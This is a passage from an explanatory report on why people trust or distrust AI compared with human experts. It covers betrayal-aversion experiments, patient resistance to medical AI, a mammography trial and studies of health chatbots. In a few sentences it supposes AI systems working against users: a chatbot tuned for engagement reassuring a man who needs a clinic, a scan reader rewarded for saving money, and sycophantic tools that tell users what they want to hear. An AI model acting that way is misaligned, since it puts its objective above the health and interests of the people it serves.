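| Killed by the airbag | – | 0.01% |
| Total risk of death | 2% | 1.01% |
| Deaths in 10,000 serious accidents | 200 | 101 |

Car A is nearly twice as deadly, yet most people chose it when the two researchers used the same figures in a follow-up, as Newsday reported. When the researchers blamed the extra 0.01% on something other than the airbag, most people chose Car B, so difficulty with the arithmetic probably doesn't explain the preference for Car A. Choosing Car A means accepting 100 more crash deaths in every 10,000 accidents to avoid one death from the airbag. On the numbers, that makes sense only if being killed by an airbag is more than a hundred times as bad as being killed by the crash.

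*Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reported five follow-up studies. More people took the safer option when something dampened their emotional response, such as positive imagery or a picture of the risks. More also did so when choosing for someone else, which suggests that many would not defend their own choice as a general rule. In a version that Time described, the extra deaths came either from the force of the airbag or from its failure to open, and people minded the failure to open less. If this carries over to medicine, patients might forgive a program more readily for missing a tumour than for recommending a treatment that injures them, even where the harm is the same.

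None of the participants can have thought that the airbag meant them harm. Koehler and Gershoff reasoned that people trust safety products even though an airbag cannot promise anything. This is hard to reconcile with Baier's view that betrayal requires a failure of goodwill. It also means that an AI system sold as a protector could make people feel betrayed even if they are sure it has no mind. A driverless car that prevented a hundred deaths for each one it caused would present the public with much the same trade-off as Car B.

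How strongly people react seems to depend on the protection they expected. In the 2003 research, participants reported more betrayal when a military officer committed treason than when an orchestra conductor did, because the officer had a duty to protect the country.

Researchers disagree about whether betrayal aversion is a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often rely on moral rules of thumb. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accepted the general claim but denied that it covered cases with a risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion is hard to defend as a way to choose a car, since the stated totals already include the risk from the airbag and picking Car A only raises the chance of dying. It is more sensible as a way to treat airbag makers. Aimone and colleagues note that customers who feel betrayed may punish a company with complaints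 and bad reviews, and that courts may add punitive damages. A company that expects this has an extra reason to make sure its airbags don't kill anyone.

### Better odds from a person than from a lottery

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) measured how much people dislike betrayal. A player chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. In the trust game, a second player decided the outcome, receiving $15 for treating the first player well or $22 for letting them down. In another version, a lottery decided the outcome, with the same payoffs to both players. In a third, the lottery affected only the first player.

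Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked players how likely the good outcome would have to be for them to take the gamble. The average answer was 54% when a person decided the outcome, 32% when a lottery decided it and also paid another player, and 37% when the lottery affected only the player. People therefore required the good outcome to be about 20 percentage points more likely when a person decided than when a lottery did, for the same money.

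The minimum acceptable probability follows from how good or bad each outcome feels:

minimum probability = (value of the sure outcome − value of the bad outcome) / (value of the good outcome − value of the bad outcome)

If only the dollars matter, the break-even chance of the good outcome is (10 − 8) / (15 − 8), or about 29%. By design, this was close to the share of players who proved trustworthy (9 out of 31). Someone who requires a 54% chance must find the bad outcome worse than its $8 suggests. Solving the equation for the bad outcome gives a value of about $4.13 when a person decides and about $7.65 in the lottery with another player. By this rough conversion of the group averages, being let down by a person was about $3.50 worse than bad luck.

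The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) again found that people were generally less willing to take a risk when the risk came from another person. But *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) notes that a 2007 study only partly replicated the original result. Players' expectations may also explain some of the gap. Players who assumed that most strangers are decent, but didn't assume a lottery would turn out well, would have felt a bad result in the trust game as a bigger loss.

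Aimone and colleagues removed that difference by having 56 students play both games with the same odds. On average, the students asked for odds of 53.5% from a person and 49.4% from chance, a gap of only 4 points. But individual students varied widely. About 45% wanted better odds from the person, by 24 points on average, while 32% wanted better odds from chance and 23% treated the two alike. Some of these differences are probably noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Still, it would be wrong to assume that everyone is betrayal averse.

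These results seem to conflict with Bigman and Gray's, because people preferred a lottery, which has no mind, to a person, but preferred Dr Jones to the mindless HealthComp. The difference may lie in what the person stood to gain. The other player in the trust game earned $7 more by betraying his partner, while Dr Jones had no stated reason to harm Jason. On this reading, people want the decision-maker to have a mind if it is on their side, but would rather it had no mind than a motive to cheat them. A program could then have an advantage over, say, a financial adviser who earns commission, as long as its users don't think it is trying to sell them things for the company that owns it. Neither team tested this, because neither had a machine play the other player's role.

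Betrayal aversion also seems to be useful between people. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found more reciprocity and more profitable exchange in laboratory groups where some members were averse to betrayal. One explanation is that people are less willing to betray someone when they know it will hurt. A program doesn't feel this reluctance, so with AI any deterrent has to work on the people who build and sell it.

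### How much each quality counts

These experiments show that people care about more than results, but do not measure competence and good intent on a common scale. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on 20 AI systems that comes closer to doing so. In it, performance mattered more for Google Maps, and morality mattered more for killer drones. The drone result fits Bigman and Gray's findings reasonably well, since the missile strike produced one of their widest gaps. But the preprint has not been peer reviewed, and ratings of overall trust may not predict what people would do.

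Everett and colleagues also divide the moral side of trust into whether an AI seems ethical, meaning that it follows moral norms and tries to do good, and whether it seems sincere, meaning genuine. Sincerity was hardly an issue for earlier automation, but it matters more for chatbots, which have a reputation for "lying" because they sometimes state falsehoods fluently.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined what leads people to see competence or good intent in a machine. They showed 270 US Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant displayed either one function (a summary) or three (a summary, topic tags and a fact-check), with or without a short explanation of its output. Participants then rated how intelligent and human-like the assistant seemed, and how far they agreed with statements such as "This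 AI assistant has my best interests in mind".

On average, participants rated the assistant's competence at 5.40 out of 7, its integrity at 4.81 and its good intent at 4.14, almost exactly neutral. The table shows how strongly each impression was associated with each rating when the other impression was held constant. A value of 0.65 means that someone whose impression was one standard deviation higher tended to give a rating 0.65 standard deviations higher.

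| Impression | Competence | Integrity | Good intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems intelligent | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Seems human-like | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

People who thought the assistant seemed more intelligent also tended to rate it higher on competence, good intent and integrity, and the link was strongest for competence. Seeming human-like added something only for good intent, meaning how much people thought the assistant cared about them. Its links with competence and integrity could easily have been chance.

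Part of the strongest link is almost true by definition, because the intelligence scale asked whether the assistant was competent. All the ratings also came from one questionnaire after a brief look at the assistant, so people who thought it cared about them may have rated it more human-like as a result, rather than the reverse. The features that Mao and colleagues assigned at random had no reliable effect on any form of trust. They also did not measure whether people followed the assistant's advice, so the study helps to explain why people perceive good intent but not how much that perception counts.

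### Whether a machine's intent matters

If the philosophers are right that a program has no motives, perhaps a patient should ignore intent and judge the program only by its error rate. On this view, the aversion that Bigman and Gray measured is a habit people formed by dealing with other people, and it does not suit machines.

But the company behind a program does have intentions, and they can shape what it builds. A company that sells scan-reading software may want to find more cancers, or to sell more follow-up scans. Knowing what the company wanted is not enough to judge the program, though. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the values designers intend, the values the design embodies, and the values that show up in practice. Suppose a company that wants to help patients trains its program to agree with doctors' past readings.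 The program will also learn the doctors' mistakes, and a hospital may then use it on patients those doctors never saw.

A system can also work against its user without anyone intending harm. Developers build these systems to increase a chosen quantity, called the objective. If a health chatbot's objective is to keep people talking, it may reassure a worried man when it should send him to a clinic. Its objective differs from his, whether or not it has feelings. A more competent chatbot would make the problem worse because it would be better at keeping him talking.

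The most practical reason to care about a program's objectives is that no test covers every situation. Imagine two programs that each misread 1% of ordinary scans, which make up 98% of the total. The other 2% are unusual scans that the tests left out. The first program's makers rewarded it for finding disease, and it misreads 10% of the unusual scans. The second program's makers also rewarded it for saving the hospital money, so it tends to report that the patient is well when a scan is unfamiliar, and it misreads 60%. Their published error rates are identical, but out of 10,000 scans the first program will misread 118 and the second 218. We use people's goodwill to predict what they will do in such cases. A doctor who cares about her patient will probably stop and ask for help when a scan puzzles her. Knowing what a program was built to do can help in a similar way, though less reliably,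 because its behaviour in unfamiliar cases may surprise even its makers.

A patient therefore has good reason to want to know about intent, but her impression of it may be unreliable. Everett and colleagues note that irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead people about someone's character. They also cite a preprint in which people saw "sycophantic" AI tools, which tend to tell users what they want to hear, as more intelligent and more moral. Mao and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that seeming human-like leads people to see good intent. If it does, a company could gain trust by giving its assistant a warm manner without changing what the assistant is built to do.

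Faking good intent may be harder than it sounds when the stakes are high. HealthComp's expressive voice did not persuade people to let it decide about Jason's operation. But that was a recording in a 2018 experiment, and current chatbots can keep up a friendly conversation for hours. Doctors can fake a kind manner too, and patients have never had a sure way of telling. For both doctors and AI, actions that require some sacrifice are a better guide to intent than manner, such as a company reporting its failures when silence would be cheaper. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, lost its permit in 2023 after giving regulators an incomplete account of a crash.

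## Medical diagnosis: why patients prefer a doctor to an equally accurate machine

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered some people a stress assessment by a doctor and others the same assessment by a computer with a comparable record. Those offered the computer were less likely to sign up. In a second study, participants would pay more to switch from a computer to a comparable doctor than to switch the other way.

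The paper reported ten studies on care ranging from skin cancer screening to heart surgery. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, disputed the conclusion drawn from three of them. Participants in those three studies compared a human provider with a second provider, either another human or a computer, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. The table gives the average answers when the second provider was a computer with a better record than the human.

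| Type of care | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Every average is above 4, so people leaned towards the better computer. Pezzo and Beckstead concluded that patients do not resist a machine when they know it is better. Longoni and her co-authors had instead emphasised that participants favoured a superior computer less strongly than they favoured a superior human with the same record. Both descriptions fit the data. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agreed that a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh people's reluctance to use a machine. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants similarly chose HealthComp at 95% over Dr Jones at 75%.

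Another of the ten studies tried to measure how much reluctance to use a machine affects people's choices. Participants chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). From these choices, Longoni and colleagues estimated how much each feature added to or subtracted from a provider's appeal. The estimates were −29.78 for being a machine, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. They concluded that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and with a wider range it might well have mattered most. Reactions to provider type also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52.23. If those reactions followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the machine at equal accuracy and price.

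### The worry about being overlooked

In most of the studies that looked for a cause, participants read that the doctor and the computer were equally accurate, so doubt about the machine's accuracy probably doesn't explain these results. Longoni and colleagues proposed a different cause, uniqueness neglect, which is the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's own case. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted the computer more, and a statistical analysis linked the worry to the resistance.

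The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the computer's care as personalised, when the computer only supported a doctor's decision, and when participants were choosing for somebody else. The last result is the most informative, because if participants had simply disbelieved the accuracy figure, they should have refused the computer for somebody else too.

Uniqueness neglect is still partly a doubt about accuracy. A patient may accept that a program misreads five scans in a hundred and yet expect it to be less accurate on hers, because that rate is an average over other people. Publishing the average again or improving it slightly does not address this doubt. Some patients may also want to be recognized as individuals even if it makes no difference to the diagnosis. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote Qin's pooled analysis, told MIT Sloan that people have a "psychological need to be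 recognized as a unique individual". The 2019 studies do not separate this need from the fear of a wrong diagnosis.

### How well people understand their doctors

Patients often complain that an algorithm is a "black box", meaning that nobody can see how it reaches its answer. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that part of the problem is what people believe about doctors. They asked some participants how well they understood the way a doctor examines skin scans for cancer, and asked others the same about an algorithm. Participants then explained the steps and rated their understanding again.

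After people had to explain how a scan is read, ratings of how well they understood the doctor's method fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while ratings for the algorithm fell only from 3.99 to 3.83. People had overestimated how well they understood the doctor. In further experiments, this false sense of understanding made them more willing to use a doctor than an algorithm. It may also contribute to uniqueness neglect, if patients compare the program with an imagined doctor who considers everything about them.

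A short explanation of how the algorithm works reduced the preference for the doctor. Some participants saw a picture of the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones. In one experiment, the gap in willingness to use the doctor and the algorithm shrank from 1.08 points to 0.58, and in another it vanished. Cadario and colleagues also ran Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. When the advertisement explained that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, 6.36% of viewers clicked on it, compared with 3.29% without the explanation.

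A click shows curiosity rather than a decision to rely on the app. The explanation also left out how often the algorithm is right, so an inaccurate app could attract as many clicks with the same advertisement. Patients are more willing to use a program they feel they understand, but their trust is better calibrated only if the explanation helps them tell a good program from a bad one.

### The same advice under different labels

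A doctor and a program usually give different advice, which makes it hard to tell whether people are reacting to the source or to the content. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, avoided this problem by showing everyone the same answers. In two studies, 2,280 people read online exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. The researchers told some people that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together. Only the last was true, since ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them.

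In the first study, people rated advice labelled as a doctor's as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathic (d = 0.27) than advice labelled as an AI's. A randomly chosen reliability rating of the doctor's advice would be higher than one of the AI's about 58% of the time. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow advice labelled as an AI's. They found all the versions equally easy to understand, so the label did not lower every rating.

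Uniqueness neglect probably explains only some of this. Reis and colleagues asked participants to take the patient's perspective, but the advice was still for somebody else, and Longoni and colleagues had found no resistance in that situation. Although the wording was identical, the lower empathy ratings suggest that people also missed a sense of being cared for, which is closer to good intent than to competence.

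The effect on behaviour was much weaker. At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so in both the doctor and AI groups, compared with 23% of those who thought the two had worked together, a difference that could be due to chance. Saving a link requires no commitment, but the result suggests that people who rate AI advice lower may still want to try it.

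People's preference for a doctor can reverse when they don't know the source of the advice. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study in which 300 people rated unlabelled AI answers as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, an experiment published in June 2026, found that people considered advice more credible from a nurse than from AI, but that how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more. An answer's label and how intuitive it seems are not good guides to whether it is correct.

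### How distrust can make a diagnosis worse

Most of these studies treat the machine's accuracy as fixed and measure how people respond to it, but a diagnosis also depends on what the patient reports. University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* that tested whether people report less to a machine. Researchers asked 500 people to write symptom reports about unusual headaches or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read the report, and others an AI chatbot.

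The reports written for the chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently the writer needed care. This difference also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, so play-acting is a less likely explanation. The chatbot reports were also about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for the doctor. Length is a crude measure, since a short report can include the one fact that matters. But a patient who reports a bad headache without mentioning that it came on within seconds has left out a sign that she might need to go to hospital.

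Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor and a program each judge 90% of complete reports correctly, but only 70% of reports that lack an important symptom. If 10% of patients leave out such a symptom when they write to the doctor and 25% do so when they write to the program, the doctor will be right 88% of the time and the program 85%. Patients would see the program do worse, and their distrust would seem justified, even though the two are equally skilled.

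A developer would find this hard to notice, because standard tests give a program complete case descriptions, which are better information than patients supply. The researchers warn that the loss is "invisible to standard model benchmarks", according to Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the study's co-authors works. People who consult chatbots on their own have the same problem, and Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* lists incomplete information from users among the causes of failure.

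Uniqueness neglect, doubts about the program's skill and concerns about privacy may all lead people to write less, according to the study. The experiment shows that people's reports change when they believe the reader is an AI, but it doesn't show which of these reasons explains the change. Some people may simply assume that a computer needs short, search-like phrases. The proposed remedies would help whatever the reason. Developers could show users an example of a good report and have the program ask for missing details, as a doctor does.

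Longoni and colleagues suggested that many patients may instead prefer an algorithm when an illness carries a stigma, as sexually transmitted diseases do. A patient who would hide a symptom from a doctor might tell a program about it, and would then get a better diagnosis from the program.

### Being told, and having a say

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. In the survey, 72% said it is extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about using AI in their care. When asked about particular tasks, 81% wanted to know if AI makes a diagnosis, 81% if it analyses scans, 72% if it takes notes during an appointment and 56% if it schedules appointments.

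Nearly half of respondents (46%) were unsure whether a provider had used AI in their care, while 16% said one had and 37% said none had. About half (53%) thought they had little or no say over its use. Most (63%) wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had.

These answers suggest that people want disclosure and control, which better accuracy would not give them. Most people wanted to be told even about a scheduling program, which could hardly misdiagnose anyone. The wish for control is consistent with the forecasting experiments, in which people used an imperfect algorithm much more once they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Disclosure also has practical value, because a patient who doesn't know that a program read her scan cannot ask how it performs on people like her or request a second reading.

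Pew's respondents did not have to weigh disclosure against a longer appointment or another form to sign, and some of the 63% might give up their say if it meant waiting weeks for a radiologist. Disclosure is also different from consent. A hospital that tells a patient AI will read her scan but offers no alternative gives her no more control than she had before. Asking for consent to every scheduling tool, though, would be tiresome and would make patients less likely to read the form about their diagnosis. A sensible rule might require a general notice for administrative uses and a real choice where AI shapes the diagnosis.

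People may think less of doctors who disclose their use of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults saw fictional advertisements for family doctors that either didn't mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5.

| Rating | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
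|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Any mention of AI lowered all four ratings, even when the doctor used it only for paperwork. The drops were small, and they may partly reflect the advertisement format, since readers may wonder why a doctor would boast of using AI. Still, the two surveys together show that patients want to know when a doctor uses AI but think a little less of one who tells them. This gives doctors a reason to keep quiet, though a patient who found out later could fairly question their integrity. Reis and colleagues suggest that doctors explain why they use AI and how it benefits the patient, which requires a conversation.

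Familiarity with AI does not reliably make people trust it more. Pearson's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?* describes a survey of 1,762 Americans in which frequent users of AI trusted AI-assisted diagnoses more, while people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted them less. The second group may know more about AI's weaknesses, or may overestimate how much they know.

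### AI beside the doctor and AI instead of one

Researchers disagree about whether keeping a doctor involved removes patients' resistance to AI. It did in the 2019 studies, but in the labelling experiments people rated advice from a doctor and an AI no higher than advice from an AI alone. Another experiment, *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, found that people preferred a doctor alone, followed by a doctor with AI, then AI alone. Trust and willingness to disclose information followed the same order.

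The division of labour may explain some of the conflict. In the 2019 study, the doctor made the decision and the computer supported it. In the labelling experiments, the joint advice came from a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised, so the doctor may have seemed like a proofreader. Research that Cambridge Judge Business School describes also suggests that the doctor's role matters. People held the hospital more responsible for harm to a patient if AI had been involved, but they blamed the hospital less when the doctor had combined the program's output with an independent assessment than when the doctor had played a smaller part.

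Some patients are willing to have AI replace their doctor entirely. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, 52.9% of US respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the AI were 1.48 times as high when respondents' own doctor told them that scientific studies had proved it more accurate than specialists, which would raise a 45% share to about 55%. Separately, a promise that clinic staff would listen carefully to the patient's preferences and values multiplied the odds by 1.27.

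The best evidence on how well such a partnership performs comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software therefore replaced one of the two radiologists for most women but never both, and it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

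*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover almost 106,000 women. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
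| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%. It met that aim, since the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (uncertainty range 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but chance could easily produce a difference this large.

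The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the sensitivity figure just as much. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

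MASAI nevertheless gives good grounds for trusting this arrangement at least as much as the old one, but detection rates cannot show whether women would choose it. Lund University notes that the examination feels the same to the woman, because the software is used only when somebody reads the images. She would therefore not know about it unless someone told her. Swedish regions are already introducing AI into routine screening.

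Removing the remaining radiologist would be a much bigger step. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms, found that an older version of one program gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. If the program had cleared every lower-scoring scan on its own, it would have missed the other cancers. Patients might also trust it least when it found nothing wrong, which would be its most common result because most women who go for screening are healthy. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation when the result was that nothing was wrong.

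Keeping a doctor in charge may reassure patients more reliably than it catches errors. Sánchez reviews smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and in which even doctors with training in AI followed its mistakes. Following a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias. Doctors can also gain little from a good program. In one trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and written cases leave out the work of getting the facts from a patient.

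### When uniqueness neglect is a mistake

People who feel unique are not necessarily unusual in any way that affects a diagnosis. A man with an eccentric job and strong opinions may still have a mole that looks like thousands of others. Patients are willing to let strangers use the computer, but each patient is a stranger to others. If a program is as accurate as a doctor across all patients, it cannot be worse than the doctor for every one of them.

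A program that is more accurate than doctors overall can still be less accurate for some patients. Suppose a hospital's program reads 95% of scans correctly and its doctors read 94% correctly. If nine in ten of the hospital's patients resemble those whose scans were used to train the program, it may do worse than the doctors on the remaining tenth.

| Patients | Share | Program correct | Doctors correct |
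|---|---|---|---|
| Well represented in the training data | 90% | 96% | 94% |
| Poorly represented | 10% | 86% | 94% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 94% |

In this invented case, most patients who refuse the program are making a mistake, but a patient in the smaller group is right to refuse it, even though it does better on the published average. To know this, she would need figures for how both the program and doctors do on patients like her. Doctors may also have seen few such patients, so a program that does badly on her group could still do better than they would.

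Accuracy can also fall when a program moves to a new hospital. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. He searched for studies of doctors using AI and found no eligible ones from Latin America, where hospitals usually import such tools without testing them locally. If a patient there wonders whether a program suits people like her, it is possible that nobody has checked.

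The program may lack relevant information even about a patient from a well-represented group. For example, a shadow on her chest scan could be a scar from an operation that her doctor remembers but the program has no record of. The doctor's advantage here is extra information, so the remedy may be to give the program her history or to let the doctor overrule it.

Labelling a program "personalised" is a poor answer to any of these problems. In the 2019 studies the label was enough to remove people's resistance, but a company can apply it to a program that uses no more information about the patient than before. A patient would learn much more from the program's error rates for different groups of patients, measured where it is in use.

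Hospitals should not wait for patients to ask for such figures. According to research described by Cambridge Judge Business School, language models may downplay the symptoms of some demographic groups when writing clinical notes. In Pew's June survey, 64% of Black adults wanted to know if AI was making a diagnosis, compared with 86% of White adults, and another 15% of Black adults were unsure. A program that worked less well for Black patients would therefore harm a group whose members were less likely to say they wanted to know AI was being used.

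## Chatbots that give health and financial advice: distrusted in surveys, followed in practice

People tend to say they would rather take important advice from a human expert, but many ask a chatbot anyway. *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, an article from the University of Michigan's Erb Institute, describes two experiments on health and money that Larkin and his team published in 2021. In one, participants strongly preferred a human expert's advice to an AI's. In the other, participants imagined either having a tumour that might spread or might stay harmless, or owning investments mostly in oil and gas companies. They chose between acting at once and waiting a year, and then received advice. They moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's, whether the advice was to act or to wait.

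Participants preferred humans more strongly in health than in finance because they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones. They responded to the AI in much the same way in both fields. An AI adviser's disadvantage therefore seems to depend partly on the reputation of the human profession it is compared with.

By June 2026, 34% of US adults used AI chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). In the same Pew survey, most people wanted doctors to disclose their use of AI.

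### Why people ask a chatbot anyway

The table gives six of the eight purposes, with figures from Pew Research Center.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To work out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% |
| To ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing | 18% |
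| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

A person can have any of these reasons without thinking that a chatbot knows more than a doctor. Larkin's participants received free advice without waiting, but a parent with a coughing baby at three in the morning is choosing between a chatbot, a search engine and waiting. She could prefer doctors, say so in a survey and still ask the chatbot.

Cost matters to some users. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. But in Pew Research Center's survey, upper-income adults were more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots for health (48% compared with 28%).

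The people who distrust chatbots and the people who use them are also partly different people. Among adults who were more concerned than excited about AI, 21% used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. A country can therefore look distrustful on average and still have many users, without anyone acting against their own views, although some worried adults do use chatbots for health.

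Many users have doubts too. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information*, published in April 2026, found that users were more likely to call chatbots' health information convenient than accurate. Only 18% rated it extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. Among people who got health information from doctors and other providers, 65% gave that information the same rating, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. Yet in the June survey, 47% of chatbot health users found the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% somewhat helpful.

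These answers are consistent if people mostly use chatbots as a starting point. An explanation of a lab result can be useful even if the reader later checks it with a doctor, and more than half of the users in the Gallup survey turned to AI before or after an appointment. Asking a chatbot whether to see a doctor is riskier, because a person who wrongly stays at home doesn't see the doctor who might have caught the mistake. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

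The same gap between what people say and what they do appears in emotional support. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness. Yet younger adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support.

### Why good models did not lead to good decisions

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot leads people to the right medical decisions. Nearly 1,300 people took part. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath. Participants had to say what was probably wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

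Some participants used one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), according to AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). A control group used other sources, such as a search engine.

Without a human user, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The control group did no worse on either measure.

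Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The main result supports a narrower claim, that the chatbots did not improve on what people would otherwise have done. This is still a poor result, given that the models easily passed medical exams.

The researchers traced the failure to how people and the chatbots interacted. People often did not know what information the model needed, and small changes in how they asked a question produced very different answers. Many answers mixed good and bad suggestions, which people struggled to tell apart. AFP reports that some participants also misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

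Failures at each step compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of people describe their symptoms fully, and that the chatbot names the right condition for 95% of them and 30% of everyone else. The right condition then comes up in about 76% of conversations. If people pick it out from the other suggestions 45% of the time, only 34% end up with the right answer.

In this example, making the chatbot perfect on full descriptions, the skill that medical exams measure, would raise the final figure to only 36%. Getting everyone to describe their symptoms fully would raise it to 43%, and helping people pick the right suggestion 90% of the time would raise it to 68%.

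All three models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But at least one newer product has performed badly even when tested on written cases, with no confused user involved. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions. It advised too little urgency for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of problems that people could have managed at home. Because it makes both mistakes, users cannot correct for them by always being more cautious than the chatbot, or always less.

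### Following advice that is wrong

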